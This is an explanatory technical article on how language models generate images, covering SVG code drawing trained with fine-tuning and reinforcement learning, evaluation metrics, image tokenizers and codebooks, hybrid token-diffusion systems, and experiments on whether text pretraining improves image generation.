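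Training can also pass on the scorer's stylistic biases. Chen and colleagues' model tended to use plain red and blue when trained with CLIP as the scorer, but muted greys and greens when trained with SigLIP.

### Combining the two methods

For copying pictures, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work much better together than either does alone. Rodriguez and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images. They fine-tuned it on 1.7 million pairs of pictures and SVG files, then used reinforcement learning on about 16,000 pictures, with 64 attempts at each, or roughly a million drawings in all. They also tested each stage alone. DINO in the table is a vision model used to compare what two pictures show.

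| Training | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.1 | 78.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.2 | 81.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 8.6 | 93.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 96.1 |

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce drawings that the model already sometimes makes, so it does little for a model that rarely writes a decent SVG file. Fine-tuning the model first gets it to write decent files often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

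Rodriguez and colleagues' own results don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning is essential for drawing from text as well. They trained Qwen3-8B to draw from captions with reinforcement learning alone. On captions of photographs, an AI judge's rating of its accuracy rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, above the 3.37 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After training on icon captions, its rating for icons rose from 3.77 to 4.13, below Claude's 4.62. The judge belonged to the same family of models as the one that supplied the rewards, which may have favoured the trained model. Chen and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning. Model size alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning is needed, since Rodriguez and colleagues had no success with a 3-billion-parameter model, while Chen and colleagues successfully trained a different one of that size.

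According to Rodriguez and colleagues, Qwen3-8B is a text-only model and can't take images as input. It learned to draw better only from scores, but those scores came from a model trained on images, so its drawings after this training can't show what a model learns from text alone. Chen and colleagues describe their own method as an indirect way of passing a vision model's knowledge to a language model.

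### Looking at the canvas while drawing

A score reduces a picture to one number. A model that accepts images could learn more by looking at the drawing itself, and two projects from 2026 train models to do this.

In *Render-in-the-Loop*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the model its unfinished drawing after every step. The model writes the code for one part, software renders everything so far, and the picture goes into the model's sequence before the model writes the next part. Each picture takes up only 49 positions in the sequence, so a long drawing still fits. The group prepared 850,000 SVG files for this training and split complicated paths into separate shapes to provide more intermediate stages. They also added a check during drawing that rejects a new part if it barely changes the canvas or nearly repeats the code before it.

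They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Version | Icons: FID | Icons: CLIP similarity | Illustrations: FID | Illustrations: CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 148.7 | 0.262 | 155.8 | 0.221 |
| Training with the canvas in view | 128.0 | 0.294 | 137.9 | 0.235 |
| The same, plus the check | 127.6 | 0.293 | 137.8 | 0.237 |

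Nearly all the gain came from training with the canvas in view. The check barely changed these averages, though it fixed some drawings in which the model kept redrawing the same leaf. Looking at the canvas makes each drawing take about 1.5 times as long, mostly because the model writes more tokens; rendering takes a few hundredths of a second.

Liang and colleagues had GPT-5, which lacked this training, copy illustrations step by step with the canvas in view. The copies looked less like the originals than when it wrote the whole file at once. This is consistent with how little GPT-6 Astra benefited from seeing its work. The model that Liang and colleagues trained can only add shapes, so it has to paint over early mistakes.

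Wang and colleagues have the model finish a draft before it sees the rendered picture. The same model then scores the picture, lists criticisms and suggestions, and rewrites the code, repeating this cycle for up to three rounds. To teach it to do this, they had an early version draw pictures for 50,000 prompts and asked GPT-4o to criticise the results. They used the poor drafts as training examples of what to fix. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to GRPO in which the model learns from pairs of drawings to make the better one more likely than the worse one.

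In their tests, fine-tuning improved FID from 71.1 to 30.2, the preference training lowered it to 29.8, and three rounds of revision lowered it to 26.2. The revision rounds also helped models with no special training, lowering GPT-5's FID from 35.9 to 32.7 and Grok-4's from 41.4 to 32.9. The GPT-5 result seems to conflict with what Liang and colleagues found, but reviewing a finished draft is closer to how these models normally work and lets them delete parts of it. Some of the gain may also come from the extra attempts, since GPT-3.5 improved its drawings over repeated rounds in the MIT experiments without seeing any of them.

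The FID values in the two projects aren't comparable, because each used its own reference pictures.

### What the scores measure

FID improves when drawings resemble the reference pictures in style, which gives an advantage to a model fine-tuned on similar pictures. The fine-tuned model in *IntroSVG* has a better FID against the reference icons than every general model in the comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 30.5. But the general models follow the request more closely, as measured by CLIP similarity. GPT-5 scores 0.278 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.285, compared with 0.253 for *IntroSVG*.

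CLIP similarity also misses many differences between drawings. In the tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the trained Qwen model had a slightly higher average CLIP score than OpenAI's o3, 0.272 against 0.268, but o3 scored 77.5 for getting colours, positions and counts right, against Qwen's 60.8. The two tests used different requests, but the pattern makes sense because CLIP gives a picture of five apples and two bananas about the same score for "three apples and four bananas" as it gives a correct picture. CLIP's bias towards photographs also affected the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues. Their model's accuracy rating for icons rose by 0.36 points, but its CLIP score rose only from 30.1 to 30.3 out of 100.

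Pixel error can mislead in other ways. *StarVector* shows two copies of a planet, one by its own model and one by LIVE, a program that fits curves to an image. Only StarVector's copy kept the planet's smooth shading, yet it had about seven times the pixel error of LIVE's. None of these measures assesses the code, either. In the copying tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, LIVE had the lowest pixel error, but its files were on average about 18,000 tokens longer than the originals, which makes them very hard to edit.

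Newer benchmarks therefore test more than the finished picture. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorted 300 real SVG files into easy, medium and hard by the number of paths, control points and complex commands, then tested 22 models on eight tasks: two kinds of question about the code, three kinds of editing, and drawing from text, from images and in a new style. All the models did worse on more complex files. On questions about colours, shapes and positions, GPT-4o fell from 83% correct for easy files to 42% for hard ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 33%. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

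*VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied on people instead of automatic captions and edits. More than 20 annotators drew rough sketches, wrote descriptions and made complicated changes to real SVG files, such as turning a pie chart into a bar chart. The benchmark's four tasks are turning a sketch into SVG, editing a file, drawing from text and describing a drawing. An AI judge, which the group checked against human ratings, contributes to the score for each task. The score for drawing from text is the average of the judge's rating, CLIP similarity and DINO similarity, so CLIP's weaknesses still affect a third of it.

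The group also used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on all four tasks at once, starting with short examples and moving to longer ones. They scaled rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each prompt's group, which gives less weight to prompts where all the drawings score about the same. In results from March 2026, about two days of training on eight graphics processors raised the model's overall score from 58.74 to 66.05 out of 100, which matches GPT-4o and beats a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The overall score gives describing a drawing the same weight as each of the other tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better drawing.

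## How a language model produces an image as tokens

Code that draws an image is text, so a language model can write it with the tokens it already has. To produce an image directly, the model needs extra tokens that stand for pieces of images. It also needs an image tokenizer, a trained program that turns images into these tokens and back. The tokenizer's encoder describes an image as vectors (lists of numbers), its codebook is a fixed list of vectors to choose from, and its decoder turns the chosen vectors into pixels.

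The idea is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's original DALL·E, from 2021, continued a caption with 1,024 image tokens, and Google's Parti did much the same in 2022 with up to 20 billion parameters. OpenAI switched to diffusion for the later versions of DALL·E, then returned to image tokens with GPT-4o in 2025.

### From patches to codebook entries

*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares tokenizers that turn a 256 × 256 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of tokens. Each token corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel patch, which takes 768 numbers to store as raw colours.

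The encoder, a neural network, computes one vector f for each patch. The tokenizer then compares f with every vector in the codebook, c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and picks the closest:

token = the number k for which ‖f − cₖ‖² is smallest

The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between numbers in the same position. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the codebook has three entries, and the encoder describes a patch as (0.8, 0.3).

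| Token | Codebook entry | Squared distance from (0.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |

The patch becomes token 2. When the decoder later receives a 2, it looks up (1, 0) and cannot recover the original (0.8, 0.3). Real vectors are longer and real codebooks have thousands of entries, but the rule is the same.

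The decoder works on the whole grid at once, so the same token can produce different pixels depending on the tokens around it.

### Training the tokenizer

Developers usually train the tokenizer on pictures before they train the language model to use it. Part of the training loss brings the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries closer together. If z is the entry that the tokenizer picked for f, this part is:

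codebook loss = ‖stop(f) − z‖² + β‖f − stop(z)‖²

"Stop" means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term therefore changes the codebook, moving the entry towards the encoder's vector, and the second changes the encoder, moving its vector towards the entry. The number β sets the weight of the second term. In the example, both squared distances are 0.13.

The rest of the loss compares the rebuilt picture with the original:

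picture loss = pixel difference + perceptual difference + adversarial loss

The pixel difference alone would favour blurry pictures, because a blur is a safe guess when the exact position of each blade of grass is unknown. The perceptual difference compares the two pictures using the internal features of a vision network, which respond more to texture and shape. For the adversarial loss, developers train another network, the discriminator, to distinguish rebuilt pictures from real ones, and the decoder's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. This makes the pictures sharper, but some of the added detail was not in the original.

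Large codebooks are hard to train this way because training adjusts an entry only when it is the closest match, so entries that are never the closest stay useless. *UniCode²* (Chan, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the codebook before training. It runs SigLIP, the picture-and-caption model also used to score SVG drawings, over millions of images and groups the resulting vectors into 500,000 clusters, whose centres become the codebook entries. These entries stay fixed for choosing tokens, while a second copy can change as the language model learns. About 99% of the entries are used.

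### Adding the tokens to a language model

Li and colleagues begin with text-only Qwen3 models. For a tokenizer with 16,384 codebook entries, they add 16,384 new tokens, each with its own list of numbers, and extend the model's last layer so that it also computes a probability for each image token. Two more tokens mark where an image starts and ends. Xing and colleagues could set the initial numbers for their SVG tokens using the words that describe those tokens. Image tokens have no such descriptions, so Li and colleagues give each one random initial numbers with the same average and spread as the existing lists.

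The group then trains the model on sequences that contain a caption, the start marker, 256 image tokens and the end marker. The loss is the same as in SVG fine-tuning, with image tokens in place of SVG tokens. At first, 80% of the captioned examples have this order. In the other 20%, the image comes first and the model learns to write the caption. About a tenth of the training examples contain only text.

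Image tokens are much harder to predict than words. After training, the smallest model had an average loss of about 7.4 per image token with one tokenizer, equivalent to choosing among about 1,700 equally likely tokens. For the words of a caption, with the picture already in the sequence, the loss was about 1.7, equivalent to choosing among about five. A model with a high loss on image tokens can still produce good pictures, because many different tokens would work equally well for a patch of grass, for example.

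To make an image, the software puts the user's request and the start marker into the sequence, and the model generates image tokens one at a time, just as it generates text. Most models fill the grid row by row from the top left. When the grid is full, the decoder turns it into pixels.

The software often strengthens the influence of the caption with a technique called classifier-free guidance. Li and colleagues prepare for this by removing the caption from 10% of the image-generation examples. During generation, the model scores each possible token with and without the caption, and the software exaggerates the difference:

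guided score = score without caption + s × (score with caption − score without caption)

If s is 3, a token that scores 2 with the caption and 1 without it ends up with 4. A token that scores 1 in both cases stays at 1.

As in SVG fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token from correct earlier tokens, but when it generates an image it relies on its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) also describes this mismatch. If the model places the top of a door too far left, it has to fit everything below around that mistake.

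### Better copies, worse pictures

The tokenizer that rebuilds pictures most accurately doesn't always give the best language model. Larger codebooks help with rebuilding. Li and colleagues found that increasing the codebook from 1,024 to 16,384 entries improved the FID of rebuilt pictures from 2.24 to 1.37. In another comparison, a stronger discriminator improved this FID from 0.81 to 0.51, but the finished model followed prompts no better, and its accuracy on questions about pictures fell slightly, from 52.3% to 51.3%.

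A tokenizer that copied pictures less accurately also led to a better model. The group trained this tokenizer with an extra loss that ties pictures to their captions. Its copies were worse, with an FID of 2.23 instead of 1.86, but the finished model's score for following prompts rose from 0.67 to 0.69, and its accuracy on questions about pictures rose from 57.2% to 61.3%. The gain in predicting captions was largest for the names of visible objects, probably because a token that tends to appear with the word "dog" is more useful to a language model than one that records the exact direction of the fur. These models had only 0.6 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

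### A picture in 1,105 tokens

Bridge uses both kinds of token. Wang, Han and colleagues, a group that includes ByteDance researchers, built it from InternVL3-8B, which accepted images but could produce only text (*Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pretrained MLLMs*, 2025). For each picture, Bridge first generates 81 semantic tokens, which record the general content and layout, and then 1,024 pixel tokens, which record the details. Each pixel token covers a 16-by-16-pixel patch, and a 32-by-32 grid of patches makes a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

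The size of a codebook determines how much information one token can carry. A token chosen from 65,536 entries can carry up to 16 bits, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536, and one chosen from 16,384 entries can carry up to 14.

| Kind of token | Number | Codebook entries | Bits per token | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 81 | 65,536 | 16 | 162 |
| Pixel | 1,024 | 16,384 | 14 | 1,792 |
| Both | 1,105 | | | 1,954 |

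The raw picture takes 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 bytes, about 400 times as much. The compression is even stronger than that because Bridge's decoder receives only the pixel tokens. The semantic tokens affect the picture only by influencing which pixel tokens the model generates after them.

Fourteen bits can't record everything in a patch of 256 pixels. A patch of sky loses almost nothing, but a patch of small print might contain two or three letters, and the nearest codebook entry may not distinguish an "e" from a "c". A distant face may come out as a plausible but different face, because the decoder fills gaps with the kind of detail it learned in training. This loss matters most in editing, where the model regenerates the whole picture, including the parts the user wanted to keep.

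The 81 semantic tokens make the sequence only 7.9% longer, but they help the model a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the model with different tokens and tested them on GenEval, which checks whether images show the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts.

| Semantic tokens | Pixel tokens | GenEval (out of 1) | DPG-Bench (out of 100) |
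|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.48 | 71.7 |
| 81 | 0 | 0.56 | 73.7 |
| 81 | 1,024 | 0.61 | 75.8 |
| 729 | 1,024 | 0.60 | 73.4 |

The model first generates semantic tokens, which serve as a rough plan of the picture. Without them, it would have to generate the texture of the top-left corner before anything in the sequence determines what the picture will contain. A longer plan of 729 tokens was no better. In the version with no pixel tokens, a separate decoder produced the picture from the semantic tokens alone.

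The finished Bridge scored 0.74 on GenEval, or 0.82 when a language model rewrote the prompts. Its training pictures included output from GPT-4o, FLUX and Seedream 3.0, so some of its ability comes from other image generators.

### Training all the weights together

The simplest way to add images to a language model is to keep training all of its weights on text and pictures together. But those weights also hold what the model learned from text, so training on pictures can overwrite it.

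In *LMFusion*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3, a text-only model with 8 billion parameters, on equal amounts of text and captioned pictures. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a passage, fell by 15% at first and later recovered only to 7% below the original. When they trained the text weights at a tenth of the normal rate, the gap shrank to 2%, but the model became worse at both making and describing pictures.

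These experiments used diffusion for the pictures instead of codebook tokens, but image tokens can interfere with text too. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the same text had different text losses depending on the image tokenizer. The differences largely disappeared when the group kept the pictures but stopped training the models to produce them. This suggests that the interference comes from learning to generate pictures rather than describe them. The effect was small, with losses of 2.883 and 2.873 in one comparison.

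### Keeping the text weights frozen

LMFusion avoids the damage by leaving Llama 3's weights unchanged and adding a second set for pictures. In each layer, text goes through the original weights and picture data through the new ones. The attention step, where the model combines information from different positions in the sequence, uses both text and picture data, so the picture can still depend on the caption. If a conversation contains only text, the calculation is exactly the same as in Llama 3.

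LMFusion is a hybrid that writes text one token at a time but represents a picture as 256 patches of continuous values and removes noise from all of them together. Shi and colleagues compared it with Transfusion, an earlier model that makes pictures the same way but has a single set of weights and was trained from scratch.

| Model | Training compute | HellaSwag | Caption quality (CIDEr, higher is better) | Image FID (lower is better) |
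|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | – | 60.0 | – | – |
| Transfusion | Full | 51.0 | 32.0 | 8.70 |
| LMFusion | Half | 60.0 | 38.3 | 8.75 |
| LMFusion | Full | 60.0 | 38.4 | 8.61 |

LMFusion keeps all of Llama's text ability and generates images about as good as Transfusion's with half the training compute. Its reported 3.6% improvement in image generation applies only without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, as in the table, the half-compute version is very slightly worse than Transfusion. The nine-point gap on HellaSwag exaggerates how much training on images harms text ability, because Transfusion was trained on 0.25 trillion text tokens and Llama 3 on over 15 trillion. LMFusion's new image weights start as a copy of Llama's, but this comparison doesn't show whether Llama's text training improved the images.

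This design needs more memory because the model has twice as many weights. It doesn't need twice the computation, because each token or patch uses only one of the two sets.

Bridge applies the same idea to codebook tokens. It keeps a frozen copy of InternVL3 for text and for the pictures a user uploads, and trains a second copy to generate image tokens. Wang and colleagues compared a small-scale version with a model that used one set of weights for everything. The separate weights raised the GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.63 and a combined score for understanding pictures from 90.1 to 108.0, but lowered the DPG-Bench score from 77.2 to 76.3. They didn't test text-only skills, but the frozen copy should answer text-only questions just as InternVL3 does.

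### Drafting tokens for a diffusion model

In another hybrid design, used by UniCode², the language model generates tokens that describe the picture roughly, and a diffusion model turns them into a finished image. UniCode²'s tokens come from SigLIP, so they record what is in each part of the picture but were not designed for rebuilding exact pixels. The language model generates them one by one, a small network converts them into the form that a diffusion model such as FLUX expects, and the diffusion model adds the detail. To connect FLUX, Chan and colleagues trained only the small network, on 200,000 images. Reusing a diffusion model that already makes good pictures reduces the training needed, but it gives the language model less control over the final pixels.

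In *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a step in which the language model criticizes its own draft. They noticed that a unified model might draw five apples when the prompt asks for four, then count them correctly when asked to check the picture. In their system, UniReasoner, a Qwen language model writes a draft in image tokens, compares it with the prompt, and writes down what is wrong, such as a missing object or the wrong number of objects. A diffusion model called SANA then makes the picture from the prompt, the draft and the criticism.

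Scores rose from 0.79 to 0.88 on GenEval and from 84.5 to 86.3 on DPG-Bench. The group kept SANA's weights frozen, so the gains must come from the information it received. Tests with parts of the system removed show where the improvement came from.

| What the diffusion model receives | GenEval overall | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Prompt rewritten by the language model | 0.82 | 0.72 |
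| Prompt and draft | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Prompt, draft and criticism | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The draft alone helped no more than rewriting the prompt, probably because the diffusion model copied the draft's mistakes. The criticism led it to depart from the draft. Scores were also higher with drafts made of SigLIP-based tokens (0.88) than with drafts made of tokens designed to rebuild pixels (0.84).

Ren and colleagues updated the language model's weights, which may have harmed its text ability, as the experience with Llama 3 suggests. They reported no ordinary text tests, so the published results don't show how large any loss was.

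*Know, then Draw (2026)* links token prediction and pixel generation more closely. It trains a model to predict image tokens from captions, freezes it, and then adds diffusion modules that reuse the frozen model's internal calculations to produce the image. The diffusion modules learn from the tokens of real pictures and receive generated tokens only after training.

GPT-4o may also combine tokens and diffusion, as outside observers guessed in 2025. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) tested this by running GPT-4o's images through a classifier that distinguishes images made by diffusion from images decoded directly from tokens. The classifier consistently labelled them as diffusion. This is reasonable evidence that diffusion produces the final pixels, but it reveals little about the earlier stages because the test used only finished images.

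### An open model from 2026

Outsiders can examine a recent hybrid directly because the Chinese company Z.ai has published the weights of its 2026 image model. According to the model's page, *GLM-Image*, the company started with GLM-4-9B, a text model with 9 billion parameters, and added image tokens to make the token generator. The generator first produces about 256 tokens as a compact version of the image, then about 1,000 to 4,000 more, depending on the image's size. A diffusion decoder with 7 billion parameters then produces the pixels.

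At the largest size, 2,048 pixels on a side, each of the roughly 4,000 tokens covers a patch about 32 pixels square. That is four times the area of a patch in Bridge, so the decoder has to supply more of the detail.

On a test of drawing words in several places in a picture, GLM-Image got 91% of words right, ahead of 86% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and 83% for Qwen-Image, a diffusion model guided by a language model. GLM-Image's decoder includes a separate module for the shapes of characters, which may explain the lead, so the result doesn't show that image tokens are better for lettering. On DPG-Bench, where lettering matters less, GLM-Image scored 84.8, below Qwen-Image's 88.3. Z.ai gives no scores for ordinary text tasks, so it is unknown whether the original language model became worse at them.

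Generating thousands of tokens and then running a large diffusion model is slow. On a single Nvidia H100 processor, *GLM-Image* took 27 seconds to produce a picture at 512 pixels on a side, 64 seconds at 1,024 and 253 seconds at 2,048, according to its code page. The software had little optimisation, and the company expected to reduce these times.

### Continuous values instead of tokens

Replacing each vector with the nearest codebook entry discards information. A model could avoid this loss by predicting the encoder's vectors directly. In the example with two-number vectors, it would output (0.8, 0.3) instead of token 2.

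A language model normally gives a probability to every item on a list, but there is no list of all possible vectors. Continuous models therefore often use a small diffusion network to produce each vector. They can also fail in a way that models using a codebook can't, by producing a vector unlike any the decoder was trained on. For example, when UniReasoner (Ren et al.) replaced the draft's tokens with continuous values, the GenEval score fell to 0.72, below the 0.79 it got with no draft at all.

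*Rethinking Discrete Tokens* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2025) combines the two approaches in a system called DisCon. An existing model, RAR-XXL, first generates ordinary image tokens. DisCon then uses them as a guide for predicting continuous vectors, and its decoder makes the picture from the vectors alone. The tokens narrow the possibilities to, say, a brown dog facing left, and the vectors specify the exact shade and texture of the coat.

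| Model | FID of rebuilt pictures | FID of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| RAR-XXL (tokens) | 2.28 | 1.48 |
| MAR-L (continuous values) | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| DisCon-L (both) | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| LightningDiT (diffusion) | 0.28 | 1.35 |

The continuous model MAR-L rebuilds pictures better than RAR-XXL but generates worse ones. This fits the explanation that continuous values preserve more detail but are harder to predict. DisCon improves on both models, though part of its advantage over MAR-L comes from a better encoder and decoder, the same ones LightningDiT uses. DisCon also needs RAR-XXL's 1.5 billion parameters plus its own 558 million, while LightningDiT does slightly better than DisCon with 675 million in total.

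DisCon shows that continuous values can improve image quality. It was trained on ImageNet pictures with category labels and contains no language model, so we can't tell from it how much continuous values would reduce a language model's text ability.

### When the decoder falls behind

Developers often finish training an image model by rewarding it for pictures that match the prompt or that people would prefer. They can use the same reinforcement learning as for SVG drawings. But unlike an SVG renderer, which follows fixed rules and handles any valid file, an image decoder is a trained network that works reliably only on token sequences similar to those it learned from.

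The decoder learned from the tokens of real pictures, but as the scores push the language model towards certain tokens, the model starts producing combinations that real pictures seldom contain. *RankE* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch latent covariate shift. The decoded image may have visible flaws even when the tokens match the prompt exactly.

LlamaGen-XL is a token-based image generator with 775 million parameters. During reinforcement learning with CLIP as the scorer, the statistical distance between the model's tokens and those of real pictures grew by 24%. The model also came to rely on fewer codebook entries.

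Their remedy is to train the two parts in turn. The parts can't learn together in one step because, as with SVG, corrections can't pass backwards through the choice of tokens. First, they keep the decoder fixed and update the token generator using GRPO. Then they keep the generator fixed and train the decoder on the generator's new tokens, giving more weight to the pictures that scored well. To stop the decoder from drifting too far, they also keep training it to rebuild real pictures and penalise sudden changes in its output.

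| Version of LlamaGen-XL | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.54 | 15.24 | 0.309 |
| After fine-tuning | 31.86 | 16.58 | 0.374 |
| Then reinforcement learning, decoder fixed | 32.45 | 17.76 | 0.417 |
| Then decoder training only | 33.41 | 18.68 | 0.403 |
| Then both in turn (RankE) | 33.76 | 15.21 | 0.425 |

With the decoder fixed, the pictures matched their prompts better, but the rising FID indicates that they looked less like real photographs. Training both parts brought FID back to its original level. The CLIP scores are weaker evidence because they were also used as rewards in training. Training the decoder alone raised the CLIP score by more than 1.5 points even though the generator hadn't changed, so the decoder may partly have learned to make pictures that score well on CLIP. On GenEval, which wasn't used for rewards,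 RankE beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only 0.008.

The results for a second model, Janus-Pro, support the explanation less well. Its FID worsened from 18.95 to 26.73 during fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Jian and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their fine-tuning pictures and Janus-Pro's original training data. Reinforcement learning with a fixed decoder then improved the FID to 25.59, and RankE improved it to 25.19. The choice of training pictures therefore mattered far more in Janus-Pro than the fixed decoder, which was clearly a bottleneck in LlamaGen-XL.

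Z.ai also trains both parts of GLM-Image with reinforcement learning. It rewards the token generator for making attractive pictures and for matching the request, and the decoder for fine detail and accurate lettering.

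## Whether learning from text helps a model make images

GLM-Image, Bridge and many other token-based systems start from a language model that has already trained on a lot of text. This is convenient for a chatbot, which has to handle text anyway, but it may not make the pictures any better. Text could teach a model that an elephant is bigger than a door, but image tokens stand for patches of colour and texture, and the model doesn't encounter these tokens when it trains on text.

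Two experiments that trained the same network with and without text found that the text did not improve its images. Several other projects report that language skills do improve the images a model makes.

### The 2023 comparison

*Pre-trained Language Models Do Not Help Auto-regressive Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, McKinzie and colleagues, 2023) compares two copies of a language model with about 1 billion parameters, one already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of text and the other starting from random weights. Both copies had 16,384 image tokens added to the vocabulary and were then trained on 134 million captioned images. Each processed 100 billion tokens in this training, about 97% of them image tokens, because each image took 1,024 tokens and the average caption only 30.

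The two models had the same loss on image tokens throughout training, so the text-trained one didn't learn to predict them any faster. Their final FIDs were 12.21 with text training and 12.27 without, a negligible difference. The text-trained model was better at predicting captions at first, but its lead soon disappeared.

One explanation the group offers is that image tokens are too unlike words. They trained both models again on images without captions, and the losses still matched. Freezing parts of the text-trained network made its loss worse whichever parts they chose, which suggests that weights suited to text don't suit image tokens. They also tried adjusting the image tokens' vectors to make each picture resemble its caption, but this training soon stalled, and the words closest to an image token were mostly meaningless.

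The other explanation is that captions are too simple, and too small a share of the training, to maintain a model's language skills. After 5 billion tokens, the text-trained model could no longer sensibly finish a sentence about relativity. When given examples of English words with their French translations, it continued "cheese" with "I love cheese" instead of translating it.

The model's language skills had collapsed within the first 5% of training, so it had little knowledge left to apply to the pictures. The experiment therefore shows that text training gave the network no better starting point, but leaves open whether a model that keeps its language skills would draw better. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their image tokenizer wasn't designed to tie tokens to meanings, and that a tokenizer designed to do so might give a different result.

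### The 2026 comparison

In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer models. They trained a family of token-based image generators called Halcyon, with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, on about 100 million captioned images. Halcyon normally learns from no text except the captions, which total about 4 billion tokens.

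The controlled tests used the version with 0.52 billion parameters and spent part of its training budget on ordinary text. They measured results with gFD, a close relative of FID (lower is better).

| Text training | gFD | Image-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 8.366 |
| 10% of the budget | 51.6 | 8.382 |
| 20% of the budget | 52.8 | 8.388 |
| 50% of the budget | 65.1 | 8.451 |
| Added to the full image training | 49.2 | 8.371 |

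In the middle three rows, text replaced images. A model that spent half its budget on text had only half as much image training, so its pictures were predictably worse. When the group instead spent half the budget on learning to caption images, which still gave the model practice with image tokens, gFD rose only to 54.2. The shortage of images seems to have caused most of the drop in quality.

The last row is a better test of whether text helps. This model had the full image training plus the text, which took 1.5 times the total compute, and its pictures were no better.

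These models had trained on at most about 64 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is little by current standards. The group therefore tried Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on 36 trillion. After the same image training, it reached a gFD of 47.8, compared with 46.6 for an identical network that started from random weights. A lower learning rate, which might have preserved more of its language ability, gave a much worse 63.6. But a lower rate also slows learning about images, and the group didn't run the random network at that rate for comparison.

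The small differences are probably noise. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained the smallest Halcyon three times, changing only the random seed, gFD ranged from 144.1 to 154.6. They didn't repeat the larger runs. A gap of about one point between gFD scores near 48 is too small to show that text training did any harm.

The 1.6-billion-parameter Halcyon reportedly beat JiT-T2I, a diffusion model that uses Qwen3-1.7B to process prompts, with 275 times less compute. That comparison counts the compute used to train Qwen3, which other developers can download. Excluding that training compute, Halcyon used about twice as much compute as JiT-T2I.

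The 0.52-billion-parameter Halcyon is a fairer comparison, because it used less compute than JiT-T2I's image generator alone. Its pictures were somewhat less realistic, with a gFD of 48.0 against JiT-T2I's 41.0, but it followed prompts about as well, scoring 0.45 on GenEval against 0.43 and tying on DPG-Bench at about 77. A model can evidently learn from captions alone to follow prompts as well as some systems that use a language model. Neither system followed prompts well, though, and even the largest Halcyon scored only 0.29 on GenEval's counting questions.

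### What the scores miss

FID and gFD compare one whole collection of pictures with another, so neither score would change if someone paired each generated picture with the wrong prompt.

The loss on image tokens depends only slightly on the caption. Halcyon's loss was 8.366 with the caption and 8.428 without it, which is like choosing among about 4,300 equally likely tokens instead of 4,600. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about details that the caption doesn't mention, so a model could become much better at understanding requests while its total loss barely changed.

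The gap between those two losses roughly measures how much a model uses its captions. The gap was 0.062 for the Halcyon model with no text training and 0.057 for the one with text added to its full image training. The text-trained Qwen model also gained slightly less from captions than its random counterpart. So there is no sign that text training helped these models use captions.

However, these captions mostly describe what is visible. Neither comparison tested requests that depend on an unstated fact, such as a request to draw "the animal that a monarch caterpillar turns into", which doesn't mention a butterfly.

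### Stronger language models and harder prompts

Google's Parti provides some early evidence that learning from text helps. It has a text encoder for the prompt and a separate decoder that generates the image tokens. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained the encoder on web text, and on matching captions to images, before training the whole system to make pictures. This "marginally" improved the image-token loss of a 3-billion-parameter version, so they did the same for the 20-billion-parameter model. The encoder's language skills declined during image training, much as Zhang and colleagues later found. Because the encoder's early training included images, the small gain may not have come from text.

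Diffusion models seem to benefit more from a larger text encoder than autoregressive models do. Google's Imagen improved more from a larger text encoder than from a larger image generator, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary. Chandrasegaran and colleagues gave LlamaGen, an autoregressive generator, an encoder 11 times as large and saw only a small effect. Its gFD improved from 66.7 to 63.3 and its GenEval score from 0.28 to 0.30.

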